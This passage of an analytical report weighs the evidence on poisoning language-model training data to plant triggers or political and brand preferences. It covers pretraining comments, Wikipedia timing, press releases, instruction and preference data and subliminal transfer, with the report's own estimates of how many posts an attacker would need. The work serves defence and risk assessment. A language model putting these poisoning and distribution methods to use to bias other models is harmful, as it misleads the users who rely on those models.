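| 0.52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.60 million | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
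| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |

In the base models, the count predicts the shift fairly well. The first pair of runs moved the preference by 9.5 and 11.1 points, and the larger shift came from the run with the smaller share. By comparison, raising the share from 0.001% to 0.01% in a model of fixed size added between 6.5 and 11.3 points. The second pair fits less well, since its shifts differ by 4.8 points though its counts differ by only 15%. The last two pairs agree closely, but their effects were near the maximum of about 20 points, so they would agree under almost any theory.

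These results suggest that the near-constant count may extend from triggers to simple preferences, at least before tuning. They don't prove it, because the run with the smaller share of poison in each pair also used the larger model. If larger models learn more from each example, model size could hide the effect of extra clean text. Separating the two effects would require training models of one size on different amounts of clean text with the same poison. Souly and colleagues did this for gibberish by halving and doubling the training data of their smaller models, but Graf and colleagues didn't for preferences.

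Three company pairs are also too few to represent brands in general, let alone political positions. One unusual pair could account for much of the average. Even the largest model was trained on only 52 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra (own arithmetic).

After tuning, the document count is no longer a useful guide to the size of the shift. In all four pairs the larger model kept the smaller shift. In the first pair, the smaller model kept 5.5 points and the larger kept 1.5. The share doesn't explain the results in the largest model either, where increasing it a hundredfold left the final shift between two and three points. Something about larger models, or about how this tuning affects them, seems to reduce the planted preference regardless of the count or share. Since the public uses tuned models, an assessor should give these smaller figures more weight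 than the larger ones from the base models.

### Extrapolating to larger models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models usually learned more of the unwanted behaviour from poisoned data, although Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on datasets that included a small proportion of poison. In one dataset, the poison was answers hostile to Joe Biden. The results support the idea that a larger model can make up for a smaller share of poison by learning more from each example.

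Bowen and colleagues measured their models straight after training on the poison, whereas Graf and colleagues trained theirs on clean examples after the poison. This difference may explain why Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the planted preference, which may seem to conflict with Bowen and colleagues' result. Larger models may learn faster from whatever data they see last, which would help the attacker if that data is poisoned and the developer if it is clean. Neither paper tests that explanation. Bowen and colleagues' lowest poison share was 0.5%, 500 times Graf and colleagues' lowest, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the traces of text a web campaign might contribute.

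Whether poisoned data is measured by count or by share also affects the most widely quoted cost estimate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion, with false claims about vaccines. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The researchers spent about $5 generating the 2,000 articles, and estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

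That estimate assumes that the articles must make up a fixed share of the training data, so twenty times as much data requires twenty times as many articles. If the number of articles matters instead, the original 2,000 would be enough. With a fixed share, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require 200,000 articles, which would cost about $500 to write (own arithmetic). All three attackers in this report could afford that. Publishing 200,000 articles where a developer will collect and keep them is much harder than publishing 2,000, so whether the count or the share matters mainly affects how difficult distribution is.

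A theoretical paper gives another reason to be careful with extrapolation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. In their own training runs, the damage Δ approximately followed a power law in the poison share ε:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C is a constant and a is the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly the damage grows with the poisoned share. If the training objective depended smoothly on that share, the theory would generally give a = 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. To explain why the measured exponents were not whole numbers, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified learning problem in which rare, extreme examples provide much of the information. The number q describes how rare those examples are.

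The exponent in this model depends on how much data there is for each quantity the model has to learn. If data and model grow in proportion, it is q/(q + 2). If data becomes plentiful first, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, for example, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the share to a tenth of its original value would reduce the damage by a factor of 4.6 in the first case and about 32 in the second (own arithmetic).

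A curve fitted to small models could thus be badly wrong for a large one trained in a different regime. But the theory doesn't contradict the finding of a near-constant count, because it concerns general damage to a model's writing. Such damage can depend on the poisoned share of the data even if one narrow behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success, preferences or beliefs, and they used larger poison shares than most attack studies, so nobody can use their exponents to calculate how many articles it would take to change a model's view of export controls.

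### When clean text contradicts the poison

The corpus as a whole may be the wrong comparison for a belief, because the most relevant text for any given question is the text on that subject. If n poisoned and m clean documents deal with it, the poisoned share of that text is:

s = n / (n + m)

For a meaningless trigger, m is zero, so s is 100% however large the corpus is. That would explain why the number of documents needed hardly changes as the corpus grows.

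For a belief, m can be very large. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 clean documents about export controls. An attacker would need about 11,000 documents to supply 10% of the text on the subject and 100,000 to supply half. Doubling the corpus would roughly double both numbers, because it would also add clean documents on the subject. If the subject were an obscure licensing exemption covered by only ten clean pages, 250 poisoned documents would make up 96% of the text. These figures are this report's own calculations, based on assumed numbers of clean documents.

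This comparison is a simplification, because documents don't all influence a model equally. A model may learn more from a document that states a claim directly than from one that mentions it in passing, and not all clean documents on a disputed policy disagree with the attacker. Tuning can also teach a model to present both sides regardless of the balance of its training text. Still, the comparison shows why 250 documents could be plenty for a trigger or a data void but far too few for a stance on a well-covered policy.

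Graf and colleagues' experiment hardly tests this, because ordinary training text left their clean models almost neutral between the companies, with scores between 51.3% and 56.5%. Models can start with a much stronger preference on political questions. A shift of 11 points from near neutrality doesn't show how much effort it would take to reverse a view that thousands of clean documents support.

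Two of the other experiments did plant claims that clean text contradicts. Zhang, Rando and colleagues made models repeat plain factual errors, and Alber and colleagues made models produce more false statements about vaccines. A large body of accurate text therefore does not fully protect a model. But the first study used 100 million poisoned tokens and the second used one million, compared with 420,000 for the gibberish backdoor. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell from these numbers how much extra poison the contradiction required.

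Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) came closer in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, open models from Alibaba with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of texts that gave a false answer. Because the training data contained nothing else, this proportion corresponds to s, not to the poison share of a normal corpus.

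When 10% of the texts on a subject were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and over 55% when at least 90% were. The paper's abstract gives the rate as over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results contradict this at 50%. A minority of false texts had a limited effect, and the models usually gave the planted answer only when false texts dominated.

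A model's preference often stayed the same through long stretches of training and then flipped quickly to the false answer. With entirely false texts, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, although the batch size in its appendix would allow up to a million (own arithmetic). If beliefs change this abruptly, an attacker could pay for a great deal of text and gain nothing, and a test that finds no effect at one dose cannot rule out a large effect at twice that dose.

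Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the common facts should have had more clean text behind them in the original pretraining. The models were trained on the clean text first and the false text later, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes the two. This order may have reduced the clean text's protection, much as Pythia's earlier clean training did nothing to stop a backdoor. The poisoned models also became worse at commonsense reasoning and often ignored formatting instructions, so some of the change may reflect general damage rather than one belief replacing another.

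None of these experiments held the poison fixed while varying only the number of clean documents that contradict it. A test of this would plant the same kind of claim about subjects with ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand clean documents, in models of one size, and measure the answers again after realistic tuning. Until someone runs that test, an assessor can treat a few hundred documents as a plausible requirement for a trigger, and perhaps for a false detail in a data void. A stance on export controls could easily require tens of thousands, and the experiments so far don't show that the effect of even that many would survive tuning.

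## Getting those documents into the training corpus

An attacker has to post more documents than the finished corpus needs to contain, because most never get that far. With an inclusion probability p, the average number of posts needed is:

posts needed = documents needed / p

To place 250 documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor, an attacker would need 250 posts if every post got into the training corpus, and 250,000 if only one in a thousand did.

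### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Early work on this problem looked for places where an attacker's content was almost certain to be included. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found such an opening in datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images (own arithmetic), for $60, and at least 0.05% for $1,000.

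The researchers bought some expired domains themselves, returned only error messages and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied. An attacker could have poisoned any of those downloads. The researchers checked two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

Language models are less exposed to this attack, because Common Crawl stores the content of each page when its crawler visits. Someone who buys an expired domain can publish new text on it, but that text enters the training corpus only if a later crawl collects it and it passes the developer's filters.

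Wikipedia is more relevant to a text-based campaign. Developers usually get its text from official snapshots, which come out twice a month. If an editor reverts a false edit an hour after a snapshot, the falsehood stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

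The researchers made no edits, and they think such high rates are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of that dataset (own arithmetic). However, a campaign on one obscure subject might need only a handful of articles.

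After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes at all. A developer who checks them can reject any image that someone has replaced. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

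Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia capture its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from random malicious edits. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and then apply corrections from trusted editors. Judging by past records, editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no trial of either remedy.

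### The chance that a comment gets through

On most of the web, an attacker cannot be certain that a document will enter the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HalfLife, a method that estimates the probability of inclusion by multiplying the chances of passing each step. The table shows the steps for a comment aimed at a random page from Common Crawl. The last column is this report's own calculation.

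| Step | Share that passes | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The English filter keeps the page | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% | 0.13% |

For the first step, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. They then replaced comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a program that strips menus and other clutter. The last three steps are the filters used to build Dolma 3, and together they keep 5.5% of the pages. The rule-based filters remove pages that are too short, repetitive, or faulty in other ways. The quality filter is a small model that scores how useful a page looks.

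These filters evaluate the whole page, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their natural comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results did not significantly increase survival.

The average of 0.13% could be too low or too high for a real campaign. The English filter mostly removes pages in other languages, which an attacker targeting English answers would avoid anyway. If English pages do as well as the average at the other steps, the chance for a comment on a page that takes comments rises from about 4% to nearly 10%. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would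 have a chance of about 0.03% per random page (own arithmetic).

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach that many documents, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment system. The comparison shows how much of the corpus outsiders can write to, and a small group could fill only a small part of it.

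### Why advertisements fail and press releases can work

A group that has money but little time might prefer to buy advertisements on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues tested this with programmatic advertising, in which an automated auction chooses an advertisement each time someone opens a page. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive. Of those slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page's source code without running the scripts that start the auction.

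Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one that did. About three-quarters of the slots then held an advertisement, but it was in a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it topic suggestions from Google or stray code. The researchers found no advertiser's text in either test.

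Paid press releases have reached training data more successfully. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined websites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms. Many Glassbridge pages load their articles by script, so the Common Crawl copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. But press releases on the same sites were included in the page itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce one of them almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War. A campaign with a modest budget can pay to place text that reaches a model, provided the text is not loaded by script.

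### What survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested 257 to 310 documents of each kind.

Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. In documents meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the harmful answer survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger survived only 6.7%, so most of those backdoors would fail. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

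Rewriting therefore works well against meaningless triggers but poorly against propaganda, because a paraphrasing model is supposed to preserve a paragraph's meaning, and that meaning is what a viewpoint campaign wants in the corpus. If a developer rewrote its whole corpus, a campaign would need only about 50% more comments to get the same number of claims through (own arithmetic).

### How many comments an attacker must post

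A comment on a page that takes comments has about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%) of reaching the corpus. The table uses that figure for the third column and 0.13% for the last. It assumes 50 tokens per comment, about the length of the comments in the experiment. All the numbers are this report's own calculations from the results above and in the previous section.

| Text needed in the corpus | Comments included | Comments to post | Random pages to try |
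|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Gibberish backdoor, 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.3 million |
| Company preference, 520,000 tokens | 10,400 | 260,000 | 7.8 million |
| Company preference, 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens | 2 million | 50 million | 1.5 billion |

The first two rows describe the same experiment. Its documents were over thirty times as long as a comment, and nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would work as well. The attacker may need only 6,300 comments if the number of documents matters, but needs 210,000 if the number of tokens does. Both figures may be too low for gibberish, because the comments used to measure survival were readable English.

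How much text an attacker must post to create an untriggered preference depends on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training corpus determines the effect. If one person can write and post 200 comments a day, they could post 6,300 in about a month. A group of ten could post 260,000 in a little over four months, but would need 68 years to post 50 million (own arithmetic).

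Even with automated posting, an attacker would have a limited number of places to post. According to DFRLab, each crawl covers about two billion pages. At the rates above, about 68 million of those would have comment systems, and 15 million would accept comments without an account. Fifty million comments would require more than three on each of those 15 million pages, while 260,000 comments, at one per page, would require fewer than 2% of the pages (own arithmetic).

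Even the cheaper campaign might achieve little, because tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

These numbers could also be too low for other reasons. The researchers posted only on a private test site, and they acknowledge that live sites may have bot protections that a stored page does not show. Moderators would also delete some comments before a crawler collected them. The sample came from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

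Repeated crawls could reduce how much an attacker needs to post. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a family of open datasets built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. Removing them across crawls too would have left 58 million articles, so each one appeared about twice on average (own arithmetic). A comment that stays online for years could also enter a corpus more than once, although a repeated text may affect a model less than a new one.

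HalfLife also tested only one set of filters, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows how many of the same pages their filters would keep. If a company's filters kept a tenth as many, every figure in the last two columns would be ten times higher.

### Propaganda already in the archive

In an audit of a real campaign, DFRLab counted the pages Common Crawl held from the English-language site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. It found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site itself grew even faster, so the crawler was collecting only part of it.

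To find out whether propaganda had reached a finished model, the lab tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has not been tuned as an assistant. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, Llama did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

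DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result supports this in a narrow sense, since Llama could hardly have recited the article without training on a copy of it. The audit cannot support the claim for Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its pages, and DFRLab says it could not test whether a model had memorised them. DFRLab also cautions that Meta filters its data and that a page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a particular model.

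Recitation also doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers. A model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence might still describe the laboratory story as Russian disinformation when a user asks about it, once the model has been tuned as an assistant. The lab did not test how a tuned model would answer.

DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archiving does not guarantee training, which may be right. But Llama might have trained on each Doppelgänger page only once or twice, too few times to recite it. DFRLab itself attributes Llama's recall of the RT article to the many archived copies.

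The audit's least supported claim is that Pravda's 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers on Russian foreign policy. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, about 200 for every Pravda page in the archive. The state outlets' pages had already passed FineWeb's filters, while the Pravda pages had not yet been filtered. If Pravda pages survived at the 5.5% rate measured for pages with comments, about 2,200 would remain (own arithmetic). That many pages could affect answers about an obscure claim that only Pravda makes, but probably not answers about Russia's general case on Ukraine, which Russian state media had already repeated many times in the corpus.

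States that control their own press get far more text into training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared news that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted with the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open dataset. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of the phrases most typical of this material, so their developers had probably trained on it.

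The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 scripted articles and tuned it in English. When asked in Chinese, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. This is better evidence than DFRLab's that propaganda in training data can change a model's answers, and the change survived tuning. But the model had seen little Chinese text before, and the articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining, two conditions that a small group can't arrange from outside.

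Small groups have got deliberate junk into Common Crawl. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers endless generated pages or text and code with deliberate errors. They found 564 documents from three such sources in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. That page shows that activists can get text into a released training dataset, though one is far fewer than the 250 documents discussed earlier. The share of documents that survives filtering can't be calculated from these counts, because FineWeb may not cover the crawls that collected most of them.

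### Filtering the data before training

The usual filters are poor at catching false claims because they check a document's form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked code from Poison Fountain, a service that produces deliberately faulty material, and found errors in 66.5% of the samples. A public set of filters for training code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. A well-written article containing a false claim should pass text filters just as easily.

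Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect in the HalfLife tests. This may be because it compared whole pages, and two pages with the same comment can differ in everything else. It works better on articles that appear in several crawls. Removing repeats between crawls would have cut Li and colleagues' collection by half, but one copy of every distinct article would have remained.

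Graf and colleagues propose comment-aware extraction, in which the developer strips comments from a page or filters them separately from the article. If it worked perfectly, it would stop every comment counted in the table above, but it would also remove legitimate discussion and wouldn't affect an attacker who publishes whole pages. They have not measured how well this or any of their other proposals works.

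Another defense is to weight pages by provenance, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. DFRLab recommends a cruder version, in which developers search archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda and remove it before training. That would be easy for Pravda's own domains but would work much less well for text that spreads to other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the rest.

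Provenance weighting also needs enough reliable text to give more weight to, and such text is becoming scarcer. In English web crawls, Li and colleagues found that outlets under government control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the latest jump mainly to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on English answers may be small. But state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and a developer that excluded government-controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of its Uyghur text (own arithmetic).

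Developers could also compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. But ordinary pages change often, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that the size of a change is much help in deciding whether to trust a page. The same claim appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites within a few weeks would be better evidence of a campaign, but developers would have to search the whole crawl to find it.

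Website owners can act without waiting for AI companies by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, or moderating comments. Much of this depends on WordPress, the publishing software behind 85.2% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues counted. Of the 84,429 pages open to anonymous comments, 66,541 used WordPress, so a stricter default setting could end anonymous commenting on up to four-fifths of them if site owners kept the setting.

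## Poisoning fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than the open web, but much less poisoned data is needed to bias the model. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) replaced 52 of a model's 52,000 tuning examples. The share of negative answers it gave about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. One person could write 52 examples in a few days, so the difficulty of this attack depends mostly on who can get examples into the dataset.

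### Who can write to the examples and ratings

According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers build instruction data (requests paired with good answers) by pooling existing datasets, generating examples with another model, or having people write and select them. The paper describes human-written and open-source data as the most exposed to poisoning.

Public datasets are the easiest for an attacker to add data to. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that Google's FLAN models were tuned on more than a thousand open datasets, and that the Super-NaturalInstructions collection encouraged anyone to submit. Some crowdsourcing projects let volunteers sign up anonymously. An attacker could also publish a useful dataset containing some poisoned examples and wait for developers to adopt it. But these examples come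 from research projects and open models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their tuning data to show whether they would use a dataset from an unknown group.

Preference data can also come from the public. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 349,000 pairs of Reddit replies, labelled using each reply's upvotes and downvotes. Anyone with a Reddit account could have influenced those labels, probably without knowing that the dataset would exist.

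An outsider who wants to write training examples directly for a large developer needs a job at one of its vendors, and the developer may not know who wrote each example. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) note in *PoisonBench* that model owners usually lack a full record of how their preference data was made. An insider at the developer could add examples without passing a vendor's checks.

Training text generated by another model gives one party the most influence, because whoever runs that model and writes its instructions can affect every example at once. A single OpenAI model, for example, wrote all 52,000 answers in Alpaca, the dataset that Yan and colleagues poisoned.

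Some studies fine-tune a private copy of a commercial model through an API, which does not change the assistant other people use. When Yan and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, their copy gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. The result shows that a commercial model can learn the bias, but not that an outsider could get the poisoned examples into OpenAI's own training data.

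The other is to publish an altered open model. This affects only people who download the model or use a product built on it, but that could be a large audience. Fendley and colleagues report that the four most popular models on Hugging Face had over 250 million downloads combined.

### Steering opinions with instruction examples

In early experiments, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, most of them for judging whether a text was positive or toxic. They added 20 to 400 poisoned examples that associated the name "James Bond" with positive labels. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, about 2% of the data (own arithmetic), a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples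 and 77.6% with 400.

Those models classified texts, so the experiment doesn't show that they would praise James Bond in their own words. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested open-ended answers. Its attack put the name McDonald's into 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 tuning examples (1% to 10%), with no trigger. The tuned models then mentioned the company in answers to unrelated requests, more often as the share of poisoned examples rose. One listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies. Larger models in the same family were more susceptible, while the newer Llama 2 was less susceptible than its predecessor when the share was 5% or less. An invented brand had the largest effect of the names tested.

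Yan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a viewpoint campaign. Their poisoned examples paired ordinary questions about a subject with slanted answers, so the bias appeared whenever a user raised that subject. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each subject and direction of bias, with 520 poisoned examples, and asked each model 200 new questions. ChatGPT classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The table compares the clean model with the poisoned ones.

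| Subject | Negative answers, clean to poisoned | Positive answers, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% to 44.5% | 82.5% to 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% to 72.0% | 82.0% to 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% to 32.0% | 35.5% to 73.0% |

Adding the same number of questions on each subject with ordinary answers hardly changed the results, so the slant in the answers caused the shift. Even 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden to 26%. Adding more than 520 had no further effect, probably because some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements and left little room for criticism.

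Yan and colleagues suggest that answers about abortion were the hardest to turn negative because the pretraining data already contained so much discussion of it. This would fit the idea that clean text on a subject protects a model. But positive answers about abortion rose by 37.5 points, more than for Biden or OpenAI (own arithmetic). Positive answers about those two had little room to rise, so the comparison is not fair, but it does show that answers on a heavily debated subject can still shift a lot.

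These results may not apply as well to current assistants. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers tested them immediately after tuning them on poisoned data. Current assistants go through further training, and Souly and colleagues found that enough clean examples afterwards could almost erase a backdoor planted early in fine-tuning.

### Poisoned preferences

In the classic method of preference tuning, the developer first trains a reward model to score answers, using pairs of answers with the better one marked. The developer then tunes the assistant to write answers that score highly. An attacker can add pairs in which the answer marked as better favours their side.

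In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention six targets, including Pfizer, refugees and Planned Parenthood, without a trigger. For each target, they aimed for favourable mentions in some runs and unfavourable ones in others. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the Reddit dataset, about 1% of its size, and 2,000 to a smaller dataset from Anthropic, about 4.6%.

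On average, the poisoned reward models chose an answer containing the opinion the attacker wanted over the answer people had originally preferred between 80.4% and 95.2% of the time. Poisoning caused only part of this, because on the Reddit data clean reward models already preferred the attacker's machine-written answers to the original replies in 62% to 67% of cases. On Anthropic's data, the clean rates were only 14% to 31%, so the poison had a much larger effect. After one round of tuning against the poisoned reward model, the assistant wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted twice as often in most experiments.

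*PoisonBench* tested many more models, but with a trigger. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data so that 22 open models would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a request ended with a certain everyday question. They measured attack success as how much more often a poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did. The average increase over the four targets ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points across the models.

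The differences between models were hard to predict. The same poison raised mentions of Trump by 95.9 points in Llama 2 7B but by only 2.1 points in Llama 2 13B. Mentions of immigration rose by 64.1 points in Llama 3 8B but by 0.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who tested poison on one model would therefore learn little about how it would affect another, even one from the same company.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency f of the name with:

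log f = b × r − c

For Tesla in Qwen1.5-14B, b was 153.99 and c was 7.36. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but its formula suggests the opposite. A poison share of 0.1% would raise the frequency of the name only from about 0.064% to 0.074% of answers. The fit is also rough. At a 3% share, it predicts the name in about 6% of answers, while the main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points (predictions are own arithmetic, using natural logarithms).

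Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, so *PoisonBench* is weak evidence about a bias that ordinary users would encounter. A model that mentions Trump also does not necessarily support him.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the *PoisonBench* procedure to instill a stance. It poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that models would express a negative view of AI whenever a request concerned AI, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The models learned to assign higher probability to the hostile answers than to the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new requests. Measuring an attack with a reward model or a probability score can therefore overstate its effect on what users see.

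### Phantom Transfer and poison that filters miss

The training examples in all these attacks show the behaviour the attacker wants, so a careful reader could notice, for instance, that the answers about Biden were hostile. Subliminal learning leaves no such visible sign, because a "student" model picks up the bias from seemingly harmless training text written by a biased "teacher" model. In early experiments, a student trained on number lists from a teacher with a preference for owls developed the same preference. The effect almost vanished when the student and teacher came from different model families, which made it look impractical as an attack.

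In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced the effect across model families. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target while giving short answers to the ordinary requests in Alpaca, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Student models trained on the remaining text learned to be brief and to favour the target.

The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and the main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. The researchers measured success by asking 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counting how often the student named the target, which students trained on clean data almost never did.

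The table gives results for the two OpenAI student models trained on text from a Gemma 3 teacher. The control column shows results after the researchers deleted a random 10% of the data. For the filter, they told another model exactly how the attack worked and which target to look for. For paraphrasing, a model rewrote every answer.

| Student and target | Control | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
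|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is based on only 50 answers, so the margin of error can reach 14 points either way, and differences between single cells mean little. Averaged over the eight rows, the success rate was 58% in the control, 51% after filtering and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for filtering, but paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect (own calculations throughout).

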